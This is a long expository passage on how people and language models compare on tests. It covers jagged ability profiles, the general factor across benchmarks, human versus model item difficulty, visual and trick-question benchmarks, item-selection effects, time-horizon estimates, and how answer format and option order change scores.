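Deciding whether the best model is jagged requires human scores on the same two tests. Suppose people average 60 on both, with a standard deviation of 15. The model is 2.6 standard deviations above the human average in vocabulary and 2.0 below it in map reading, a gap of 4.6. If the tests correlate at .50 among people, the gap between a person's two standardised scores has a standard deviation of 1 (the square root of 2 × (1 − .50)). If the scores also follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 400,000 would have a gap this large in the same direction.

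Suppose instead that people average 95 on vocabulary and 20 on maps, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. The same model's scores of 99 and 30 are then 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations above average, which is an ordinary profile for a fairly able person. The gap between the scores doesn't by itself show that the model's abilities are uneven, since the map test may be hard for everyone.

The same thing happens in real data. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the median score was 79% on high-school American history and 9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, even though the two tests had a correlation of .67. Only the history questions were multiple choice, which exaggerates the gap, but a pupil with those two scores would still be unusual. The models were mostly small, and the best models have since mastered grade-school word problems.

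Whether a profile of scores looks even depends on the group used to scale the test. Test-makers scale each part of an intelligence test to the human average, so the average person necessarily has an even profile. If they scaled each part to the average language model instead, people's profiles would look uneven.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from, and attempts to measure it

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the image of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, in their experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4. The phrase means that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as difficult. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with very simple ones. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities correlate highly and improve together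 as they grow up.

As in people, abilities correlate highly across models and improve together from one generation of models to the next. Karpathy's contrast is about which levels of ability go together. A person who can do university mathematics can almost certainly count, but a model may reach those two levels in a different order or at very different speeds.

Measuring this requires giving people and models the same tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, test-takers work out which pattern completes a grid. In a spatial memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes needlessly. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, they discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The researchers made text and picture versions of each test. Eleven people took the memory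 and sorting tests, and nine took the text version of the matrices.

Models did better with text than with pictures on all three tests, but people did not. People solved about 44% of the text matrices, while different participants in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture version. In the memory test, GPT-5's score rose from .63 to .99 (out of 1) when the pictures came with a written description that added no new information. The model evidently could search systematically, but something about the pictures kept it from doing so reliably.

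Haznitrama and colleagues also compared each model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses with people's. Typical agreement between two people was .79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro matched that and GPT-5 came close at .72, but the other eight models were near zero or negative. Across all ten models, the average score on the new tests correlated at .86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. So models that did better on standard benchmarks also tended to do better on these tests, even though most had strengths and weaknesses unlike a person's.

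These numbers are rough because they come from so few people and models. The researchers also capped how much a model could write on each turn of the memory and sorting tests, which may have held some models back. Two of the strongest models resembled people, which suggests that unevenness could fade as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The picture matrices also show how much a general factor depends on the choice of tests. Scores on them had almost no correlation (.09) with the average of the standard benchmarks. They correlated at .87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. Including more tests like these might well produce a weaker general factor.

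### What the general factor may reflect

Larger models tend to do better at everything, but size appears to explain only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated at .54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. The gains were steepest up to about ten billion parameters and more gradual after that. Ilić and Gignac estimate that size accounts for about a quarter of the differences between models in general ability.

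Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives model size a much larger role. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 when he subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the agreement between tasks.

An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns then tried a model in which size influences several abilities and the abilities influence the scores. For each ability,

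ability = w × log(size) + remainder

where w is how strongly that ability grows with size, and the remainder is whatever size doesn't explain. Each task's score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus measurement error. He also stretched the scale of the scores near the top and near the level of guessing, so that going from 95% to 99% counts for more than going from 60% to 64%. The dominant factor broke up into three smaller ones, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion and had really been standing in for size.

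This conclusion goes further than his results. When he stretched the scale but left size out, he again got three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The stretching broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. Size did improve the fit on measures that penalise complicated models. The full model also predicted unseen tasks better on average than a rival method, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = .64). The analysis does show that the strength of a general factor depends partly on the scale of the scores, which is a reason not to take 66% or 75% too literally.

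The three smaller factors also suggest one way a model's abilities could become uneven. All three rose with model size, but they started rising at different sizes. Counting objects and reading simple formulas came first, then sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes, and finally keeping track of several objects as they swap places. If this order is right, a medium-sized model will be good at some of these tasks and bad at others because of its size. However, Kearns named the abilities only after seeing which tasks grouped together, so other data would have to confirm them.

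Release date could produce a general factor too. If every developer improves every skill each year, a table that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 will show high correlations even if skills are uncorrelated among models released at the same time. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations between his five main benchmarks stayed positive, averaging .71. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so shared progress over time explained only part of the factor.

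The "fall" in Krakauer's title rests on weaker evidence. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, and as models approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together. The narrower range weakens correlations, as it does in studies of hiring. With seven models in each group, chance is also a serious possibility.

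Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the general factor from the scores and correlating what was left. MATH (competition mathematics) clustered with GPQA Diamond (very difficult science questions), and GSM8K clustered with HumanEval (short programming problems). Seven of the ten leftover correlations were negative, and he takes this to mean that models gain one kind of ability at the expense of another.

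The negative correlations come mostly from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so after the subtraction each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, others have to be low. For five tests with equally variable leftovers, this forces the average correlation to −.25, and Krakauer found −.24. The clusters may still be partly real, because the same pairs had the highest correlations when he removed only the time trend. But in that analysis every correlation was positive, so nothing suggests that a model has to become worse at science to become better at coding. Krakauer also tested for a second factor and found nothing larger than chance would produce.

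Many models are also closely related, because developers often train an existing model a little further. A hundred variants of one model therefore don't provide a hundred independent data points. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, partly by discarding those with similar names, which is a crude way to detect related models. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on the leaderboard Kearns used derive from a few base models. In their own, much more varied collection, one factor still accounts for almost 70% of the variance, so relatedness can't be the main explanation for the correlations.

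Nobody has separated the influence of shared training data from that of a general reasoning ability. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that absorbs more of this text could get better at law, cooking and algebra without having a general reasoning ability. This resembles Thomson's explanation of the human general factor as an overlap of many small abilities. Mutualism, another theory of human intelligence, says that abilities help one another develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history. Something similar might happen in training, but correlations between finished models' scores can't show whether it does.

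Krakauer notes that developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and work to raise their scores on them. This has no close counterpart in human testing. A well-funded developer can raise many of these scores at once, which would look like general ability in a factor analysis. If this is an important cause of the correlations between benchmarks, the general factor will predict performance on popular benchmarks better than on tasks that no developer has thought about.

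### When one score mixes several abilities

Suppose that a benchmark's questions each need some mathematics and some careful reading. A single total can't show which of the two a model lacks. Multidimensional item response theory deals with this by giving each model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability. For two abilities, a simple version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × mathematics + b × reading − difficulty)))

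Suppose one model has a mathematics ability of 3 and a reading ability of −1, and another has an ability of 1 in both. On items of difficulty 0 that weight the two abilities equally (a and b are both 0.5), each model has a 73% chance of success, so their benchmark scores will be about the same. On items of difficulty 0 that need only reading (a is 0 and b is 1), the balanced model still succeeds 73% of the time, while the mathematical one succeeds 27% of the time.

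Krumdick and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to WILD, with one general ability that affects every item and further abilities that matter more for some items than others. They estimated the items' properties from 55 AI models, then predicted the scores of ten new ones. Using a new model's answers to 16 items, chosen to be as informative as possible, they predicted its scores on tasks it had not yet attempted with an average error of less than seven percentage points. A version with a single ability was about as accurate with 16 answers, but with 128 answers the version with several abilities was more accurate on every task they compared.

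The method can predict the scores of jagged models this well because it estimates each question's difficulty from other models' results, not from what people find hard. If nearly every model struggles with a certain kind of puzzle, the method predicts that the next model will too, even if people find the puzzle easy. Much of the unevenness that people notice must therefore be common to many models. The tasks in WILD are mostly short, with clearly right or wrong answers, so the method might be worse at predicting performance on long projects.

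A model that leads on several benchmarks will probably lead on the next one, and this inference is at least as safe for models as it is for people. But a high rank among models doesn't imply a high level of ability on every task. Readers who assume a leading model is equally able at everything are surprised when it fails at something ordinary, and may decide that its other scores were faked. The general factor implies only that the model will probably do better on the ordinary task than weaker models.

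The same assumption also gives people false reassurance. A company may see a model's average score rise from 80% to 90% and conclude that the model's weakest skill is now good enough, even if only its strong skills improved. Low averages can be just as misleading in tests of dangerous abilities. An average of 30% across three parts of a computer-hacking test could mean 30% on each part, or 90% on one and zero on the other two. An attacker may need help only with the part where the model scores 90%.

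## Test items that are easy for people and hard for models

Krumdick and colleagues could predict which questions a new model would fail because they knew which questions other models had failed. Most readers of a benchmark don't have that information, so they guess where a model will go wrong from their rough sense of what people find hard. Their guesses are accurate to the extent that the items people find hard are also the ones models find hard.

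### How far human difficulty predicts a model's mistakes

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. For most of these, they found a simple feature that matched what people expected to be hard, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted these features to a common scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail a question, based on what a mostly non-expert sample expected.

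Zhou and colleagues found that models were less accurate on questions that people find harder. The correlation was high for every family of models except one, and that family was an exception only on addition. People's sense of relative difficulty was therefore a useful guide to where models would do worse. It was much less useful for finding questions that a model would always get right, because the models also failed on some of the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and it was close to perfect only on the easier science questions. They also describe models that can add numbers of fifty digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", though they may get it right when the question is "3913 + 92 =".

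These models are old, and none used the long written reasoning of later systems. The Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that the mismatch persisted in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but gives no figures.

Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found no relation between how hard school mathematics questions were for people and which ones ChatGPT 3.5 got wrong. The range of questions probably explains much of the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux took all their questions from a test for schoolchildren, while Zhou and colleagues used sums of up to 100 digits and science questions from elementary to graduate level. Over a range that wide, almost any test-taker will do worse on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

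Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, put the question more directly. Their benchmark, ConsisEval, has 732 pairs of problems in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In each pair, the hard problem requires everything that the easy one does and something more. For example, an easy problem gives John two houses with three bedrooms each and asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard version gives each bedroom two windows and asks for the number of windows. The consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy problem, given that it has solved the hard one:

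consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

The sums are over all pairs, and each P is the model's probability of answering correctly on a single attempt, which Yang and colleagues estimated from repeated runs.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, with 96.8% in mathematics and 88.1% in programming. Yang and colleagues give people a theoretical score of 100%, but they tested nobody, and they set aside carelessness, which would lower a person's score. In mathematics, Llama-2 70B failed 29.5% of the easy problems overall, but only 16.3% when it had solved the harder partner. For GPT-4 Turbo, the two failure rates were 3.8% and 3.2%. Solving the hard problem therefore predicted success on the easy one for Llama-2 70B, but did little to predict where GPT-4 Turbo would make its few remaining mistakes.

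Newer evidence, with far better data on people, comes from *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 13 models with medical students, using official records from 119,878 sittings. On questions without pictures, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was .32 in the first exam and .33 in the second. These correlations are low, but the comparison was bound to be noisy because the best models got over 98% right, which leaves few errors to correlate, and each model answered each question only once.

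The second exam shows what a correlation of this size means in practice. Cirkel and colleagues identified the questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly and, separately, those that at least two leading models missed.

| Text questions in the second exam | Number | Students correct | GPT-5.4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,244 | 74.7% | 98.0% |
| Hard for students | 197 | 19.4% | 95.9% |
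| Hard for models | 323 | 63.3% | 79.9% |

Only 40 questions were in both groups. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, about 20 would have been, so questions that were hard for students were about twice as likely as others to be hard for models. GPT-5.4's error rate also doubled on them, from 2% to 4%. But anyone who looked for the models' mistakes only among the questions that students found hard would have missed 283 of the 323.

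Cirkel and colleagues asked five of the models to describe samples of the questions that were hard only for models or only for students. According to the models, the questions hard only for models involved choosing the right next step in a clinical situation, often with a legal or administrative side, while those hard only for students involved recalling a particular test, therapy or disease pattern. The researchers treat this as an impression, since no person coded the questions. They also point out that their prompt never mentioned that the questions came from a German exam, which may have hurt the models on questions about German rules.

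Models seem to contain information about what people find hard. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) recorded the activations of 60 models (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) and fitted linear probes, formulas that predict a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of these numbers. On problems from a mathematics contest that the probes had not seen, the best probe's ranking had a correlation of .88 with human difficulty. On grade-school problems whose difficulty was based on other models' results, the best correlation was .58.

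Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the two figures come from different sets of problems, and contest problems may vary more in difficulty, which would make them easier to rank. A probe also shows only that the information is available, so a model may represent a problem as easy for people and still get it wrong.

### Visual tasks that people solve in half a minute

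The largest recent gaps between people and models are in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks with five pictures each. The tasks include counting the separate loops in a tangle of ropes, following one rope through many crossings, and finding the patches of cloth that match a template. Nobody can do these at a glance, because they require looking back at the picture repeatedly. A program generated the exact layout and correct answer for each picture, and an image model then made the picture look like a photograph.

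Six leading models attempted the 85 items at their highest reasoning settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with nine correct answers (10.6%), but scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led many rankings in reasoning and programming, got three right (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1%, with a lowest score of 94.1%, and took about 34 seconds per item.

With only three participants, the human average is rough, but a gap of 85 points leaves plenty of room for error. However, an answer that is off by one counts as wrong. The models tended to undercount, and by more as the picture got more crowded. On path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first step or two.

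Zhang and colleagues note that the models solved largely different items and that no item was solved by all six. This is weak evidence that the models fail in different ways, because one model solved only two items and lucky guesses can produce scattered successes when scores are this low. GPT-5.5 got two items right without seeing the pictures.

The gap is smaller on *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a set of 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles like those in IQ tests. On the puzzles made of abstract shapes, three frontier models from 2026 averaged 53.1%, compared with 90.3% for people. On the puzzles made from pictures of real objects and scenes, the models averaged 73.9% and people averaged 97.7%. Twenty people each answered 30 questions from a sample of 300, while the models answered all of them.

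The averages also hide large differences between the three models. On abstract puzzles about rotated figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8%, not far below people's 93.3%. On rotation puzzles with real objects, it scored 35.1%, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.2% and 80.4%. People found the two versions about equally easy. Someone who had seen GPT-5.6 Sol rotate abstract shapes would reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to do about as well with photographed objects.

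A model that beats people can also be weaker with pictures than with text. In the first German medical exam, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 99.3% of the text questions and 82.5% of those with pictures, so its error rate was more than 20 times as high on the picture questions. Students' error rate was only about a quarter higher on the picture questions, but they got just 64.3% of them right. Cirkel and colleagues warn against ranking models by such ratios, because a model that makes almost no errors on text can have a very large ratio after a modest drop in accuracy.

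### The car wash and other trick questions

Should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a nearby car wash? The company Opper AI put a question like this to 53 models, and most recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 questions with similar traps. In one, the user's internet connection is down, and the model has to choose between googling the solution and calling the provider. In another, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is between walking and sailing there.

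Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged only 40% on two of the twenty kinds of question, those where a trip requires bringing an object along and those about what somebody can see from a certain position.

Tang wrote the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test any people, so the comparison rests on Tang's judgement. That judgement is reasonable for the question about the broken internet connection and less certain for those with nested negations. Adults would probably get some questions wrong, especially those with the trap hidden in a long story that includes plausible expert advice.

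Most of the models' mistakes were not random slips. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model fit three runs. If there were three, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking answered 74 questions correctly every time, and its total of 241 correct answers means it got between 7 and 16 wrong every time. A tired person who misses the trap in a question might well see it on another day, but a model that has missed it three times out of three will probably miss it again, so asking the same question again is a poor way to check its answer.

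### Why models may fail where people don't

Some mistakes with letters and digits probably come from tokenisation. Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. A model that has to count the letter r in "strawberry" may therefore receive two or three numbers instead of ten letters, and has to rely on what it learned in training about how those tokens are spelled. A person who had heard the word but never seen it written would have a similar problem. Solving an anagram also requires this knowledge, so a puzzle that only requires people to rearrange letters also tests a model's memory of spelling.

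Models convert pictures in a similar way. According to Zhang and colleagues, current models encode an image once, as a fixed series of tokens, whereas people keep moving their eyes back to the parts they need. A model can still shift its attention among these tokens as it reasons, so encoding the image once does not make the tasks impossible. But the model cannot recover detail lost in the encoding by reasoning longer. This fits GPT-5.5's results. When it reasoned more, its cost per item rose almost a hundredfold and its score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%. Another benchmark, ClockBench, tests the reading of analogue clocks, which makes a similar demand on vision because the time depends on the exact angles of the hands.

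Letting models crop, enlarge and measure the picture helps, as we would expect if lost detail is the problem. Zhang and colleagues let three models write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, and the other two solved 37.6% and 24.7%. The models did best at matching shapes, which a program can do by measurement, but none of them ever counted tangled loops correctly. Sometimes a program labeled a shadow as a path, and the model accepted the result even though looking at the program's output would have revealed the mistake. Each item took 12 to 15 minutes.

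Poor vision doesn't explain everything, though. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe and then solve 209 puzzles that are easy to put into words. When their descriptions were right, the strongest models still got about 9 to 12% of the answers wrong, which suggests that they also make mistakes in reasoning. However, the published percentages imply that Claude Opus 5 solved 27 of the 30 puzzles it had described wrongly, almost the same success rate as on those it had described correctly. Its descriptions evidently reveal little about how it found the answers, so this method can't separate errors of vision from errors of reasoning in the strongest models.

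Tang attributes mistakes like the car wash answer, which neither tokens nor vision can explain, to surface cues. In most texts that mention a short distance, walking is the sensible choice, and in this account that pattern overrides the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. The model presumably has the relevant knowledge, since it could explain that a car wash needs a car. This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of mistakes, but BrainBench does not test it. A proper test would change only the distance and check whether the advice depends on the distance or on the purpose of the trip.

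Extended thinking raised scores by only about three points. Tang also reports that it lowered scores on some kinds of question, by up to 26.7 points, and calls this an overthinking paradox. With five questions of each kind and apparently three runs, the largest drop amounts to four answers out of fifteen, so it may be due to chance.

### Gaps that closed or reversed

On some tasks that look like obvious human strengths, models score close to people or higher. In *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), test-takers see a picture, are told how one object will move, and answer a question about the scene afterwards, such as which object will then be closest. On scenes from real robot videos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 89.9% right at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 77.2% for people. On scenes from simulated homes, people scored 64.2%, higher than any model that Liu and colleagues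 had not trained for the task, though GPT-6 Astra came close with 60.2%.

The human lead on simulated scenes could easily be chance. It rests on 120 answers from people, and the 95% interval for their score runs from 55.3% to 72.2%, which includes GPT-6 Astra's score. People and models also answered different samples of the questions, and the participants were volunteers from the researchers' own lab. The human lead on real scenes is clearer, although the robot videos are public and the models may have seen them in training.

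People's mistakes were systematic too. They often answered as if the object had not moved, getting 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. They also had trouble judging distances in centimetres, and GPT-6 Astra did better at this. A researcher who assumed, as Tang did, that people would find the questions easy would have been wrong about many of them.

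Training can quickly close the gap between a model and people. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 46.9% on the simulated scenes. After Liu and colleagues trained it on similar simulated examples, it scored 76.3%, well above the human score, so the original low score seems to have come largely from a lack of such training. The improvement carried over only partly to real scenes, where the model's score rose from 42.7% to 59.6%, still below the human score.

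General-purpose models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness and much higher with another. Anyone who concluded in March that models lacked some basic human ability to learn a new environment would have had to revise that conclusion within six months. The launch score was a poor guide to how long the gap between people and models would last, though the remaining gap may still matter.

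The table below lists the visual tests. The models differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the tests by difficulty.

| Test | Best model without special training or tools | Its score | People | Answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% | 255 |
| VRIQ, abstract | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 90.3% | 300 |
| VRIQ, real objects | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 97.7% | 300 |
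| FlowBench, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 60.2% | 64.2% | 120 |
| FlowBench, real | GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 77.2% | 403 |

"Visual reasoning" is too broad a category for predicting how a model will compare with people. People seem to count loops in a tangle and judge where a moved cup will end up without effort, yet the results on these two tasks are at opposite extremes. ActiveVision also predates GPT-6 Astra, and given what happened with ARC-AGI-3, its scores may no longer hold for the newest models.

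### How the choice of items can create a gap

People who design tests to expose a model's weaknesses look for questions that models fail, so the resulting score is a bad measure of how often models fail in general.

Suppose a designer writes 10,000 questions that any adult can answer, and a model fails 1% of them. The designer discards the questions the model got right and publishes the remaining 100 as a benchmark. The model scores 0% on this benchmark, although it answered 99% of the original questions correctly. If its failures were random slips, it would score about 99% on a second attempt. A new model that is no better would also score about 99%, and journalists would report a leap from 0% to 99%. If the failures were systematic, the original model would score 0% again, even though it still fails only 1% of the original questions.

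Few real benchmarks use such a crude filter, but milder forms are common. Tang chose BrainBench's categories from published reports of model failures, online collections of AI mistakes, and his own experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% on questions from these categories, but it could give bad advice on far fewer than one in five everyday questions. BrainBench provides no way to estimate that rate.

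Results from the German medical exams show how much the selection of questions can affect scores. On the second exam, GPT-5.4 got 98.0% of all the text questions right, but only 79.9% of those that at least two leading models had got wrong. Cirkel and colleagues acknowledge that using this subset to compare the same models is partly circular. On the 197 questions that students found hardest, by contrast, students scored 19.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.9%. Nobody would conclude from a benchmark of those questions that medical students know almost nothing.

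ActiveVision is less open to this objection. Zhang and colleagues chose its tasks from research on human vision and used a program to generate the individual pictures, so the failure rates should hold for new pictures of the same kind. However, the researchers did choose abilities that they suspected models lacked. The importance of the results to a user depends on how often such tasks come up, so they matter much more to a company that wants a model to trace wires in photographs than to one that wants contracts summarised.

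Failures on items selected because models fail them are still real. One reproducible failure refutes the claim that a model never makes a certain mistake. But estimating how common the mistake is requires a sample of ordinary tasks, chosen without looking at what models get wrong.

### What a long time horizon implies about short tasks

Most of these tests compare difficulty for people and models on short questions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, uses a scale that extends to long projects. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the same shape as the Rasch model:

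P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two makes as much difference as lengthening it from eight to sixteen.

METR's figures for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are a 50% success rate on tasks of about 16 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 3.1 hours. These two points determine the curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so b is ln 4 divided by ln (16 / 3.1), or about 0.84. Each halving of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The odds are even at 16 hours, and half an hour is five halvings shorter, so the odds there are about 1.8 to the fifth power, or 19 to 1, which is a failure rate of about 5%.

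This prediction assumes that human working time perfectly predicts how hard a task is for the model, so it involves no jagged profile. Yet the model still fails one in twenty tasks that take a person half an hour, while completing half of those that take two working days. A person with the same record might also make some mistakes on short tasks, so easy failures alone are not a sign that a model's abilities are inhuman.

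The 5% figure is rough. METR regards 16 hours as a lower bound and considers measurements above it unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, the flatter curve would predict a failure rate of about 8%. If both horizons doubled, the prediction would fall to about 3%. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A model might have a small failure rate that persists however short the task, like the slips in the fuller version of item response theory, in which case the real figure would be higher. Counting failures on half-hour tasks would be much better than extrapolating from long ones.

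The same curve can show how strongly a failure on an easy task indicates a weak model. A much weaker model, with a horizon of one hour and the same value of b, fails about 36% of half-hour tasks, while this model fails about 5%. A single failure is therefore about seven times as likely from the weaker model, which makes it real evidence of weakness. But this holds only if the same tasks are hard for both models, as the curve assumes. All six models scored zero at counting tangled loops, so failing that task doesn't help identify the strongest of the six.

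It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a model because it makes an error that a child would not. Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents reacted this way to strange answers. An official assessing whether a model could help someone break into computer systems should not be reassured because it recommends walking to the car wash. The same model may write working attack code, and the only way to find out is to test it on that task.

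Trusting a model with easy work because it has done hard work is the opposite mistake, and it may be the more common one in offices, where most work is easy. A model that fails 5% of half-hour jobs has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least one of twenty such jobs, if the failures are independent. People who check the results may miss the failures. When Zhou and colleagues had participants judge models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones. Both the models' errors and the participants' oversights were rare only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. For easy work that is tedious to check, such as copying figures from a hundred invoices, an employer would have to compare a random sample of the model's results with the originals before relying on the rest.

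## Experiments that change the wording, format or test set-up

A person who knows the capital of Australia will pick it from a list whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers. To test whether models are as consistent, researchers keep a question the same, change something that should not matter, and compare accuracy on the two versions. Makers of human exams run a similar check by writing two versions of an exam and seeing whether candidates score alike on both. Psychologists call this consistency parallel-forms reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classifies the effects of formatting on models as failures of it.

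Changing a test's wording, format or set-up can change many individual answers while the average score stays the same, as long as about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some answers would change even if the same test were repeated, because models usually generate answers with some randomness. A careful experiment therefore reports how many answers changed as well as the total score, and compares that number with how many change when the same test is repeated.

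### Layout, labels and marking

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts that included a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Models remained sensitive to formatting even when they were larger, were given more examples or had been trained to follow instructions. The 76-point figure is a maximum and doesn't measure the typical effect, but a more recent paper, *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between examples.

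Some of this sensitivity comes from the marking. Many harnesses for multiple-choice tests calculate how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt, and count the most probable one as its choice, so no written answer is marked. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared rigid marking of this kind with marking by a second language model that read the answers. On a set of school science questions, the score of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the second model as marker, the standard deviation was half a point.

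Hua and colleagues conclude that templates hardly affect whether answers are correct, which is true of average scores but less true of individual answers. In their own checks, human markers judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 very difficult science questions. Its 12 answers to a question were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the questions. On the rest, its success depended on the template. Random sampling doesn't explain these differences, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

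In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran a larger experiment, testing 12 openly available models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 reasonable set-ups. The models averaged 75% in the standard set-up. They got the same question right in all six orders of the options 60% of the time, in all four prompt formats 40% of the time, and under all three scoring methods 31% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 89% in one set-up and 31% in another, which likely used probability-based scoring. Labelling the options with numbers instead of letters put Qwen3-14B in first place.

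The models answered only 11% of questions correctly in all 26 set-ups, but this is a very strict standard. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each set-up would get it right in all 26 only about a quarter of the time. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from answers that the software failed to read, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from the models. But it does show how much the published score can depend on choices that readers never see.

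Someone who sees only the 31% will wrongly think that Gemma 4 31B knows little. Someone who sees only the 89% may build the model into a program that presents questions differently or extracts the answers badly, and get much worse results. Format also affects tests of character. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, models' personality profiles depend on whether the answer options have letters or numbers. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how earlier text makes models more or less cautious in their decisions. The format changed the size of this effect and, for one model, sometimes its direction. A cautious choice in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model is cautious in general.

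### Option order and repeated questions

In 2024, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka found that reordering the answer options could change a model's score, and linked this to questions on which the model was uncertain between its top choices. Parupudi's results fit that account. The best model answered 88% of questions correctly with the options in their original order, but only 80% correctly in every order. For the weakest model, the figures were 55% and 29%.

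Reasoning models seem much steadier. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, first with the answer options in their original order and then with the options shuffled. The last two columns below show how many questions each model got right in only one of the two orders.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right only in original | Right only when shuffled |
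|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
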